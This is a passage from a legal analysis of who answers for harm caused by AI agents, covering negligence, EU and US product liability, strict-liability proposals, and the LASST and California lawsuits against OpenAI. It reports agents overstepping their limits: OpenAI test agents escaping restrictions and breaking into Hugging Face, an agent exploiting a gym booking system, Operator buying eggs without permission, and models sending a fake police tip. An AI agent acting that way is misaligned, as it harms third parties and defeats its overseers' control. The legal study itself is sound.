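The client in the bookkeeping case has a much better claim, because it hired the practice. A contract for professional services ordinarily includes a promise to use reasonable care, and the practice can't escape that promise by giving the work to software. The contract also avoids the difficulty of recovering purely financial loss, although its terms may cap the damages.

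What reasonable care required depends partly on the cost of checking. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a call to the supplier costs $10 of staff time and one payment in 5,000 would otherwise go to the wrong account. For a payment of $100,000, the expected loss is $20, so the practice should make the call. For a $500 bill the expected loss is 10 cents, and letting the agent pay without a check is reasonable. The practice could have set the agent to hold large payments for approval. Instead, its credential let the agent pay up to $120,000 without asking anyone.

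The source of the wrong number affects the claim in other ways.

| Source of the wrong number | Check that would have revealed it | The practice's position |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's typing error | Comparing the number with the supplier's genuine invoice | Vicariously liable if the employee was careless |
| A fraudster's invoice | Calling the supplier on a known telephone number | Liable if a competent practice would have confirmed the new details |
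| A garbled summary | Comparing the number with the supplier's genuine invoice | Liable if a competent practice would have checked so large a payment |

The practice is therefore likely to be liable in all three cases, and in the third it could be liable even though the builder's software made the original mistake. The client might also argue that it had authorised payments only to its suppliers, so the practice broke the client's instructions by paying a stranger, however careful the practice had been. That argument would depend on the wording of the contract.

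The outcome would be different for a $900 payment that no reasonable practice would have checked. If the builder's software had garbled the number, the practice might not have been careless, and vicarious liability wouldn't apply. The client would then have to bear the loss or pursue the creators, unless the contract promised correct payments and not just reasonable care.

### Whether the operator should pay first

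Because of that gap, some lawyers favour making the operator pay first, whether or not it was careless, and then letting it recover what it can from the creators. The operator chooses the task, sets the permissions, profits from the work and is usually the party the victim can identify. Schneier argues that a company should be as responsible for an AI agent as for a human one, since otherwise it could save money by replacing staff with software and also avoid liability for the software's mistakes.

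The main objection is that operators often can't inspect or correct the model. A small practice can stop using an agent that garbles numbers, but it can't repair the memory software, and it may learn of the fault only after a loss. It also has little bargaining power. A&O Shearman describes companies between the model developer and the customer as a "squeezed middle", liable to customers but perhaps unable to pass the cost back up the supply chain. The UKJT thinks developers of general-purpose models will rarely be liable for uses they couldn't foresee, which would make the cost harder to pass back. Lior thinks leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that the firms that host and deploy the models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

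The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving away from the person using the vehicle, though the full scheme is not yet in operation. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, then becomes responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the vehicle's driving while the system is in control, but must take over when the vehicle gives proper warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

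A 2018 Act deals with compensation separately. The vehicle's insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or work out whether the driver or the software was at fault. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer if the manufacturer was legally responsible for the accident.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI agents from the 2024 Act. One is that responsibility can shift with control. Someone who approves a particular payment is like a driver who has taken the wheel, while someone who lets an agent run unattended, as its maker advertised, is closer to a passenger. The UKJT's statement supports this only in part. On Pinsent Masons' reading, developers are more likely to be liable as systems become more autonomous. But A&O Shearman reports that the statement also warns that, at high levels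 of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law.

The comparison with cars has limits. A car's manufacturer takes over responsibility only after officials decide that the car can drive itself safely, and they can restrict where it does so. No government has certified the bookkeeping agent to pay bills. The practice also had more control than a passenger who chooses a destination, since it gave the agent access to clients' accounts, let its memory build up for nine months and set the payment limit. For a business like this, making the operator pay first seems reasonable, provided that it can get insurance and recover the money from creators whose product failed.

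The case is weaker for a consumer who subscribes to a finished product, because OpenAI controls much more of how a Dot works than the subscriber does. A subscriber who approved a purchase should normally have to pay for it. But if the Dot damaged someone else's account while the subscriber slept, the car comparison would favour making OpenAI or its insurer pay first.

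## When the creator answers for the agent

Without a contract with either creator of the bookkeeping agent, the client who lost $100,000 would have to base a claim against them on negligence or product liability. Judges and legislators developed both for products that don't choose their own methods, and several proposals would now change them.

### Negligent design, testing and release

A creator can be careless by letting an agent pay bills without a second check, testing it only on short tasks, releasing it with a known fault, or ignoring complaints after release. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define how careful AI developers have to be. American judges can again start from the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *Carroll Towing*. It compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability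 of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (P × L).

For a creator the sums are larger than for an operator, because one fault reaches every customer. Suppose 10,000 firms use the bookkeeping agent, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of losing $100,000 because the memory software garbles an account number. The expected loss is only $50 a year for each firm, so few customers would pay much to prevent it. Now suppose the builder could prevent all these errors by having the software compare every condensed number with the original, at a cost of $200,000 a year. Then

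B = $200,000 < P × L = 10,000 × 1/2,000 × $100,000 = $500,000

and the builder is careless if it leaves the check out. What counts is the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the check caught only 30% of the errors, it would save $150,000, and the builder could reasonably do without it.

Such figures are rarely available in real cases. A builder that has never run its agent for nine months doesn't know how often the memory fails. It shouldn't benefit from not having looked, because a long test is also a precaution with a cost. Judges also consider what other firms do. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging, but that it can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of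 two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, although most tug owners didn't supply them.

### What a creator can foresee

A careless creator is liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas describes foreseeability and causation as the two parts of tort law that AI challenges most, because models are opaque and can fail in unpredictable ways. Harm from an agent is even harder to foresee, because the creator may know the agent's goal but not the steps it will take to pursue it.

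The result often depends on how generally a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slid into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. His claim failed because the court thought only a splash was foreseeable.

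The Australian fitness-class case could be decided either way on this reasoning. No developer could have predicted that an agent would find that particular flaw in that gym's booking system, but developers know that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). After such a disclosure, a developer would struggle to argue that unauthorised actions on other people's websites were unforeseeable. The broader description seems fairer for agents, since customers buy them to find their own methods. It also removes a reason for developers to avoid looking for problems, provided courts ask what a careful developer would have discovered.

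### Whether an agent is a product

In product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly welded joint. Copies of a program are identical, so claims about software usually concern its design or a failure to warn.

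In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the bookkeeping agent, the alternative might be to compare account numbers automatically. This test is close to the Hand formula for negligence, so product liability is often less strict than its reputation suggests. Failure to warn is a separate claim. If the builder knew that its software sometimes changed digits when condensing notes, it should have told customers to check the numbers. A clear warning would shift more of the responsibility to a practice that ignored it.

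American courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps product liability claims out. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, says recent decisions have begun to move toward treating it as a product. The best known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbots, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design, not the content of the chatbots' messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

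The distinction between design and expression should help people harmed by agents when the harm comes from an act such as paying a bill or deleting a file, because such acts don't express ideas. It helps Shambaugh less, since MJ Rathbun harmed him with words. He would have to base his claim on a design choice, such as software that let an agent publish posts with no human review.

### The European Union's new directive

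The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, whether the software runs on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. Information is not a product, so a false account number cannot be defective, though software that garbles a correct one can be.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An agent already on the market by then stays under the 1985 rules, unless an update changes it enough to legally count as a new product.

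Liability is strict. According to the European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

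A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the European Union's new rules, this defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, updates or connected services within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Most commercial agents running in the cloud would meet that test for as long as they are in use.

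The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a victim who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the harm needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. For example, if an agent sends a payment to a stranger's account, which might look like an obvious malfunction, the manufacturer could produce a log showing that the agent used the account number an employee gave it.

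### Who made the defect

By the time of the bad payment, nine months of the practice's data had shaped the bookkeeping agent's behavior. The builder could argue that the agent was sound when supplied and that the practice's data made it faulty.

The Directive transfers responsibility only after a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Whoever makes such a modification outside the manufacturer's control and then sells the product or puts it into service becomes liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts the modification didn't affect.

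Ordinary use of an agent's memory shouldn't meet that definition, because the builder designed the agent to remember. Even a large shift in behaviour may not meet it. Shao and colleagues have shown that memories of ordinary tasks can make an agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, so a builder would now struggle to say that its risk assessment could not have foreseen such a shift. The table applies these rules to the bookkeeping agent, assuming the harm is of a kind the Directive covers.

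| What changed the agent | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An employee enters a wrong account number | There may be no defect, unless users can expect the agent to compare the number with the invoice |
| A fraudster's email plants the number | The builder may be liable if users can expect the agent to question new bank details |
| The memory software garbles a correct number | The builder is liable |
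| An upgraded model misreads the old model's notes | The builder is liable, and so is the developer if the model itself was defective |
| The practice installs a different model and removes the builder's payment checks | The practice may have become the manufacturer |

The American proposals divide responsibility in a similar way. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would treat an operator as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a bill drafted for state legislatures by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would keep the developer liable unless someone else alters the model both substantially and unforeseeably. A creator that markets an agent as learning from its customers would struggle to argue under any of these rules that the learning was unforeseeable.

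### Purely financial loss

The client would still get nothing under the Directive, because its loss was purely economic. The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not money lost without any of those. Only natural persons can claim, so a client that is a company couldn't sue under it anyway. The Directive also excludes property used only for work, and data used for work at all. If an agent wiped a photographer's computer, the photographer might recover for lost family pictures but not for a folder that also held paid work.

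Negligence law has a similar limit. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the power to an English steel factory. The factory recovered for the metal damaged in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit on further batches it couldn't process while the power was off. Judges fear that otherwise a single careless act could bring claims from everyone whose business it disrupted. American courts apply a comparable economic loss rule, with exceptions that vary by state.

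That fear is reasonable for a power cut but less so for a misdirected payment, which has one immediate victim and a fixed amount. A faulty update could misdirect payments at thousands of firms at once, and the total could be very large. But the builder could estimate that total, unlike the open-ended disruption of a power cut.

Under current law, the client would probably recover nothing from either creator, even with a complete log proving that the builder's software garbled the number. The builder had never heard of this client, so it had not taken on any responsibility that would create an exception. The practice could pay the client and then claim against the builder under the contract between them, within any limits it sets. If the practice had been careful, it might owe the client nothing, and the client would bear the loss.

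The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped, because it would have applied to any kind of loss that national law compensates. The European Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims outside the product rules still depend on each country's law. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, but German law usually doesn't.

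### The case for strict liability

Under negligence law, victims bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, and agents may cause many such accidents. Haykel (2025) recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that in February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against this kind of purchase, so it had foreseen the risk. It might also have taken reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if care can't remove the danger that agents pose to third parties.

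Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he starts from activities the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even after taking every reasonable precaution, because blasting is uncommon and remains risky when done carefully. Weil puts developing frontier AI (the most capable models) in the same category.

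Another argument for strict liability concerns incentives, as the builder's weaker check illustrates. That check would have cost $200,000 a year and saved $150,000. Under negligence the builder can leave it out, and other people bear losses of $500,000 a year. Under strict liability the builder pays the $500,000. It still wouldn't install this check, but it would have a reason to look for a better one, including methods that no claimant or judge would have thought of. It would also have to charge each customer about $50 a year more, so the price of the agent would reflect the harm the agent does. The court wouldn't have to decide how much testing was enough, but it would still have to find the cause, since the builder shouldn't pay for an employee's typing error.

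Weil is mainly concerned with disasters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he accepts that some harms are too large for any lawsuit to compensate. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a disaster that killed a million people would also exceed what any company or insurer could pay. A developer can therefore ignore part of the risk even under strict liability. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have led to a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still exists as a company. In a later commentary for LawAI, he agrees that existing tort law is inadequate for very large harms. His most recent article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

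Legislators could make developers strictly liable for harm their models cause. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would do so when a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations causes catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. Operators and users would be exempt.

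The thresholds limit the bill to disasters, but they can treat nearly identical disasters differently. If a model killed 99 people, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, but a hundredth death could remove that requirement for all the families. The computing threshold may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is aimed more directly at agents. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The bookkeeping client is one of these third parties,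 but such a rule would help the client only if it also covered purely financial loss.

### The case against it

Calo told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers without new legislation, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Usefulness matters because, under an influential American test, a judge weighs an activity's value to the community against its dangers. Common activities also tend to fall outside strict liability, and ordinary consumers already use agents. Weil can reply that only a few companies develop frontier models, however many people use them. That reply is fair for a model that helps someone make a weapon, but much weaker for a bookkeeping agent that pays the wrong supplier, and the rule for abnormally dangerous activities concerns physical harm in any case.

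Opponents also warn of harm to innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the wider economy. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) responds that the federal moratorium Frazier favours would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

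The economic disagreement is about who gets the benefits. If a product's revenue can't cover the damage it causes, making the developer pay for that damage shows that the product isn't worth selling. But developers don't capture all the good their products do, and a company that pays for every harm while customers and the public keep most of the gains may hold back something worthwhile. This objection also applies to other useful products, and a legislature could answer it with subsidies or a cap on damages. Leaving the losses with victims is an arbitrary way to support an industry. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* compares today's advocates of AI liability with earlier tort reformers and grants that both have a point. It asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks.

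Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and can't then monitor its use, repair it or withdraw it. A hobbyist might remove the safety training and run an agent on the result. Holding the developer strictly liable for any harm that follows could end open releases, which small firms and researchers rely on. But a developer that knows it can't recall a model has more reason to be careful before releasing it.

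The European Union exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity from liability, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, would hold developers of open-weight models strictly liable for five years, though only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable. MJ Rathbun's operator assembled the agent from open-source software for a private experiment. Under the European rule, if the software's developers weren't acting commercially, the victim of such an agent may have no manufacturer to sue except the company that supplied the model.

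### Bills between the two positions

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. According to Lanphear, a victim could sue for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is a strict liability claim. Breaking a relevant safety law would automatically establish a defect, while complying with it would only be evidence in the developer's favour.

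The bill's definition of harm may matter more to victims of agents than its standard of liability. The definition includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover losses like the bookkeeping client's and Shambaugh's. Both would still have to prove carelessness or a defect, but that is easier than overcoming a rule that excludes their losses.

According to Durbin and Hawley's official summary, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* also allows an operator to be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The operator can then seek repayment. If the developer is available and solvent, the court must dismiss an operator that neither modified nor misused the system. A small practice using an agent from an unreachable foreign developer would therefore carry much more risk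 than one using an American agent. Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form.

Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed moving liability the other way. Her 2025 bill would protect developers from claims when licensed professionals use their products, PYMNTS reports, provided the developer publishes the model's main design specifications and a model card describing its abilities and limits. The reasoning is that doctors, lawyers and engineers can judge a tool if they know enough about it. This works best when a professional reads each answer before relying on it. If the bill covered the accountancy practice, the practice could learn from a model card that the model sometimes makes mistakes with numbers, but not that the agent had garbled a particular account number in the sixth month. The firms that designed the memory could be immune from its claim.

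The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Weil objects in the same article that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and "no one could be liable under current law".

Some Republicans would write a duty of care into statute. A discussion draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) would require both developers and operators to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording,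 the override could prevent states from adopting the Future of Life Institute's model bills. Victims might then have a federal right based on negligence but no chance of strict liability under state law.

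## Acts that no human intended: hacking law and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Negligence depends on how carefully someone behaved, but hacking, fraud and many other wrongs depend on what someone knew or wanted, which is hard to show when an agent picked its own method. A clerk at the accountancy practice who guesses a supplier's password to fetch a missing invoice has probably committed a crime. If the bookkeeping agent does the same without being told to, it can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person, and nobody at the practice meant to break into anything.

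### What someone has to know

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One of its central offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Another is recklessly causing damage, but the access must still be intentional. In the UK, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised.

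These laws do cover someone who tells an agent to hack a rival. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through a child or a deceived messenger, and it can treat software the same way. The laws are harder to apply when the human wanted something harmless and the agent chose an unlawful way to get it. Lawyers distinguish several states of mind, which the password example can illustrate.

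| State of mind | Meaning | A partner at the accountancy practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Acting in order to bring something about | Tells the agent to get into the supplier's system without permission |
| Knowledge | Being aware that it is happening | Reads that the agent is using a guessed password and lets it continue |
| Wilful blindness | Believing it is very likely and deliberately avoiding confirmation | Suspects the agent is guessing passwords and switches off its reports |
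| Recklessness | Consciously taking an unjustified risk | Knows it has guessed passwords before and sets no new limits |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never considers how the agent gets into other firms' systems |

American courts often accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that to be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

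The distinction also affects compensation. A victim who has lost at least $5,000 in a year can often sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and recover the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring the system. In a negligence claim, a court might reject the same costs because they are purely financial losses. If nobody had the state of mind the Act requires, the victim may lose the more useful claim.

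A persistent agent can make knowledge easier to prove over time, because its reports accumulate. Andrew, who asked an agent to book gym classes, knew of one loophole by the time he made his second request. An accountancy practice that had received three reports of guessed passwords would struggle to claim that it did not expect a fourth. An operator could avoid this evidence by not reading the reports, and the doctrine of wilful blindness would apply only if the operator already suspected what they contained.

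### Two lawsuits over one breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, told OpenAI about it days later, which OpenAI says is how it found out. No one has shown that any OpenAI employee ordered the break-in. OpenAI both trained the models and ran the agents, so there was no separate operator to share responsibility.

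Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November. Both suits are in San Francisco Superior Court, but the plaintiffs give different reasons for holding OpenAI responsible.

| | LASST v. OpenAI | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main claims | Unlawful and unfair business practices, including breach of California's computer crime law | Public nuisance, and business practices that misled users and the public |
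| Theory of responsibility | OpenAI knowingly accessed another company's computers, or caused the access | OpenAI ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards, and the attack was foreseeable |
| Remedies sought | Injunctions and legal fees, but no damages | Injunction, an order to end the nuisance, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation |
| OpenAI's public reply | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified |

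#### LASST's case

LASST has to prove knowledge because it relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause someone else's computer to be accessed. The section lets the computer's owner or lessee sue, and LASST is neither. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not taking action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

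LASST instead uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws, but it still has to show that it was injured itself. As Bot Mutiny reports, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue after spending staff time responding to a threat to its mission, provided the time wasn't spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that LASST chose to hold the briefings and was not forced to divert staff time.

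*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the agents of "knowingly" entering Hugging Face's systems, and employees or officers of causing this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

To support its allegation about the agents, LASST cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on agents whose written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that while doing the company's work, a court would ordinarily attribute the knowledge to the company. Extending this rule to software would mean treating an agent as an employee for this purpose, although it isn't a legal person and can't know things in the sense the statute's drafters had in mind. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of what led to the act. If liability depended on that reasoning, developers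 would have a reason to train models to write less about what they were doing.

The allegation about employees fits existing law better, but the facts are in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says that agents had already got past their restrictions in May and June, and that OpenAI took the affected software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the first steps against Hugging Face. A court would want to know what the staff understood when they stopped and restarted the tests. If they realised that agents had escaped but avoided investigating, LASST would have a good argument for wilful blindness. If they thought they had repaired an ordinary fault, they may have been careless, but carelessness does not satisfy section 502.

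LASST will also have to specify what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports its argument that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. That would show knowledge of a danger, but not that anyone knew the agents were inside another company's computers. A judge could accept as sufficient an awareness that agents were entering outside systems, even if no one knew whose. Awareness that a model sometimes ignores instructions seems too general, since almost every developer would then count as knowing about every break-in in advance.

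#### California's case

California Attorney General Bonta's theory doesn't require a human to have known about the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Either may be enough for his case, but LASST's could depend on which happened, because only ignoring the signs could amount to wilful blindness.

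A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a highway. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The state had to prove that the companies knew of the hazard, but not that they intended to harm anyone. Bonta can use almost a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to show that the company knew of the danger. He also says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

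Some courts resist this use of nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it held that public nuisance did not extend to making and selling lawful opioids. OpenAI's position is weaker in one respect, because it was running the agents itself, whereas Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled its products after selling them. But OpenAI can question whether break-ins at particular organisations interfere with a right of the whole public.

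Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people doesn't depend on the agents' state of mind, because humans wrote the company's promises about secure testing. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he needs to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone meant to deceive. The claim would not work against a developer that had made no such promises. It also concerns only what OpenAI told the public about its tests, so it gives no general rule about who is responsible when an agent breaks into a system.

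OpenAI has so far responded through its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told the Associated Press that the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps matter mostly to the injunction, since a judge will consider whether the harm is likely to happen again. The argument that every major lab has the same problem is weaker, because a court can find a common practice unreasonable, as one did in the case of the tugboat owners without radios.

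The parties also disagree about evidence. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI returned mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. Internal messages that neither claimant has seen are likely to show what employees knew in early July, so disclosure could matter more to LASST's case than any argument about AI.

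Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Even if both succeed, Hugging Face will not receive damages from them. Bonta seeks penalties, which Stanciuc (2026) puts at $2,500 per violation in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. These penalties would punish OpenAI, not compensate Hugging Face.

On 12 November, four nonprofits, with LASST among their lawyers, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know their systems do not reliably do what the companies intend, and that the companies have no reliable way to control them. These plaintiffs too want an injunction and rely more on the companies' general knowledge of a risk than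 on knowledge of any one act.

### The defence that California removed

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which began as the bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The rule covers both creators and operators. If the bookkeeping client sued in California, neither the practice nor the builder could defend itself by saying that the agent chose the wrong account without human involvement. OpenAI likewise can't answer LASST by saying that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

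Other defences remain, because the enacted section expressly keeps them:

- On causation, the builder could show that an employee of the practice supplied the wrong account number and that its own software copied it correctly.
- On foreseeability, a developer could argue that no careful company would have expected harm of that kind.
- On the fault of others, the practice could argue that the builder's memory software was partly to blame.

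The line between the forbidden defence and the permitted ones will be hard to draw. An agent's acts are often unforeseeable because it chooses its own methods, so a defendant could use much the same evidence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. An analysis of the April 2025 version of the bill, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), quotes another committee's view that the bill sought to prevent defendants from arguing that AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text allows evidence about foreseeability. A sensible reading would stop defendants from relying on autonomy alone, but let them show what they tested for and why the result was still surprising.

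Trade groups opposed the bill. TechNet feared that it would amount to strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, but the bill's express exceptions largely answer that objection. Chamber of Progress complained that legislators were dictating what defendants may not argue before anyone had settled when victims can sue. That description is fair but gives little reason to keep the defence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the defence "theoretical" and thought no one had used it in California. The section's practical benefit may be to spare claimants years spent defeating the defence.

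#### Whether it can supply missing knowledge

Section 1714.46 probably can't help LASST prove knowledge, because it limits the defences a defendant may raise, whereas knowledge is something the claimant must prove under section 502. When OpenAI says that none of its employees knew about the break-in, it is denying part of LASST's case and doesn't need to add that the agents acted autonomously.

LASST could reply that this is the forbidden defence in other words, since the employees' ignorance matters only because the agents acted alone. That argument has some force on whether OpenAI "caused" the access. OpenAI shouldn't be able to treat its agents' choices as an outside event that broke the link between its tests and the victim. But the statute separately requires that the act be done "knowingly", and ignoring that requirement whenever software is involved would turn a law against deliberate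 intrusion into strict liability. The committee wrote that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability". It also left open how claims that require intent, such as fraud, should work when an AI is the source of the harm.

The section has two narrower limits. First, it refers to harm to the plaintiff, and OpenAI might argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST lost hours because it chose to respond. Second, it grew out of a bill about civil actions, so to convict a human or a company, a prosecutor would still have to prove every element of the crime.

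### The false police tip

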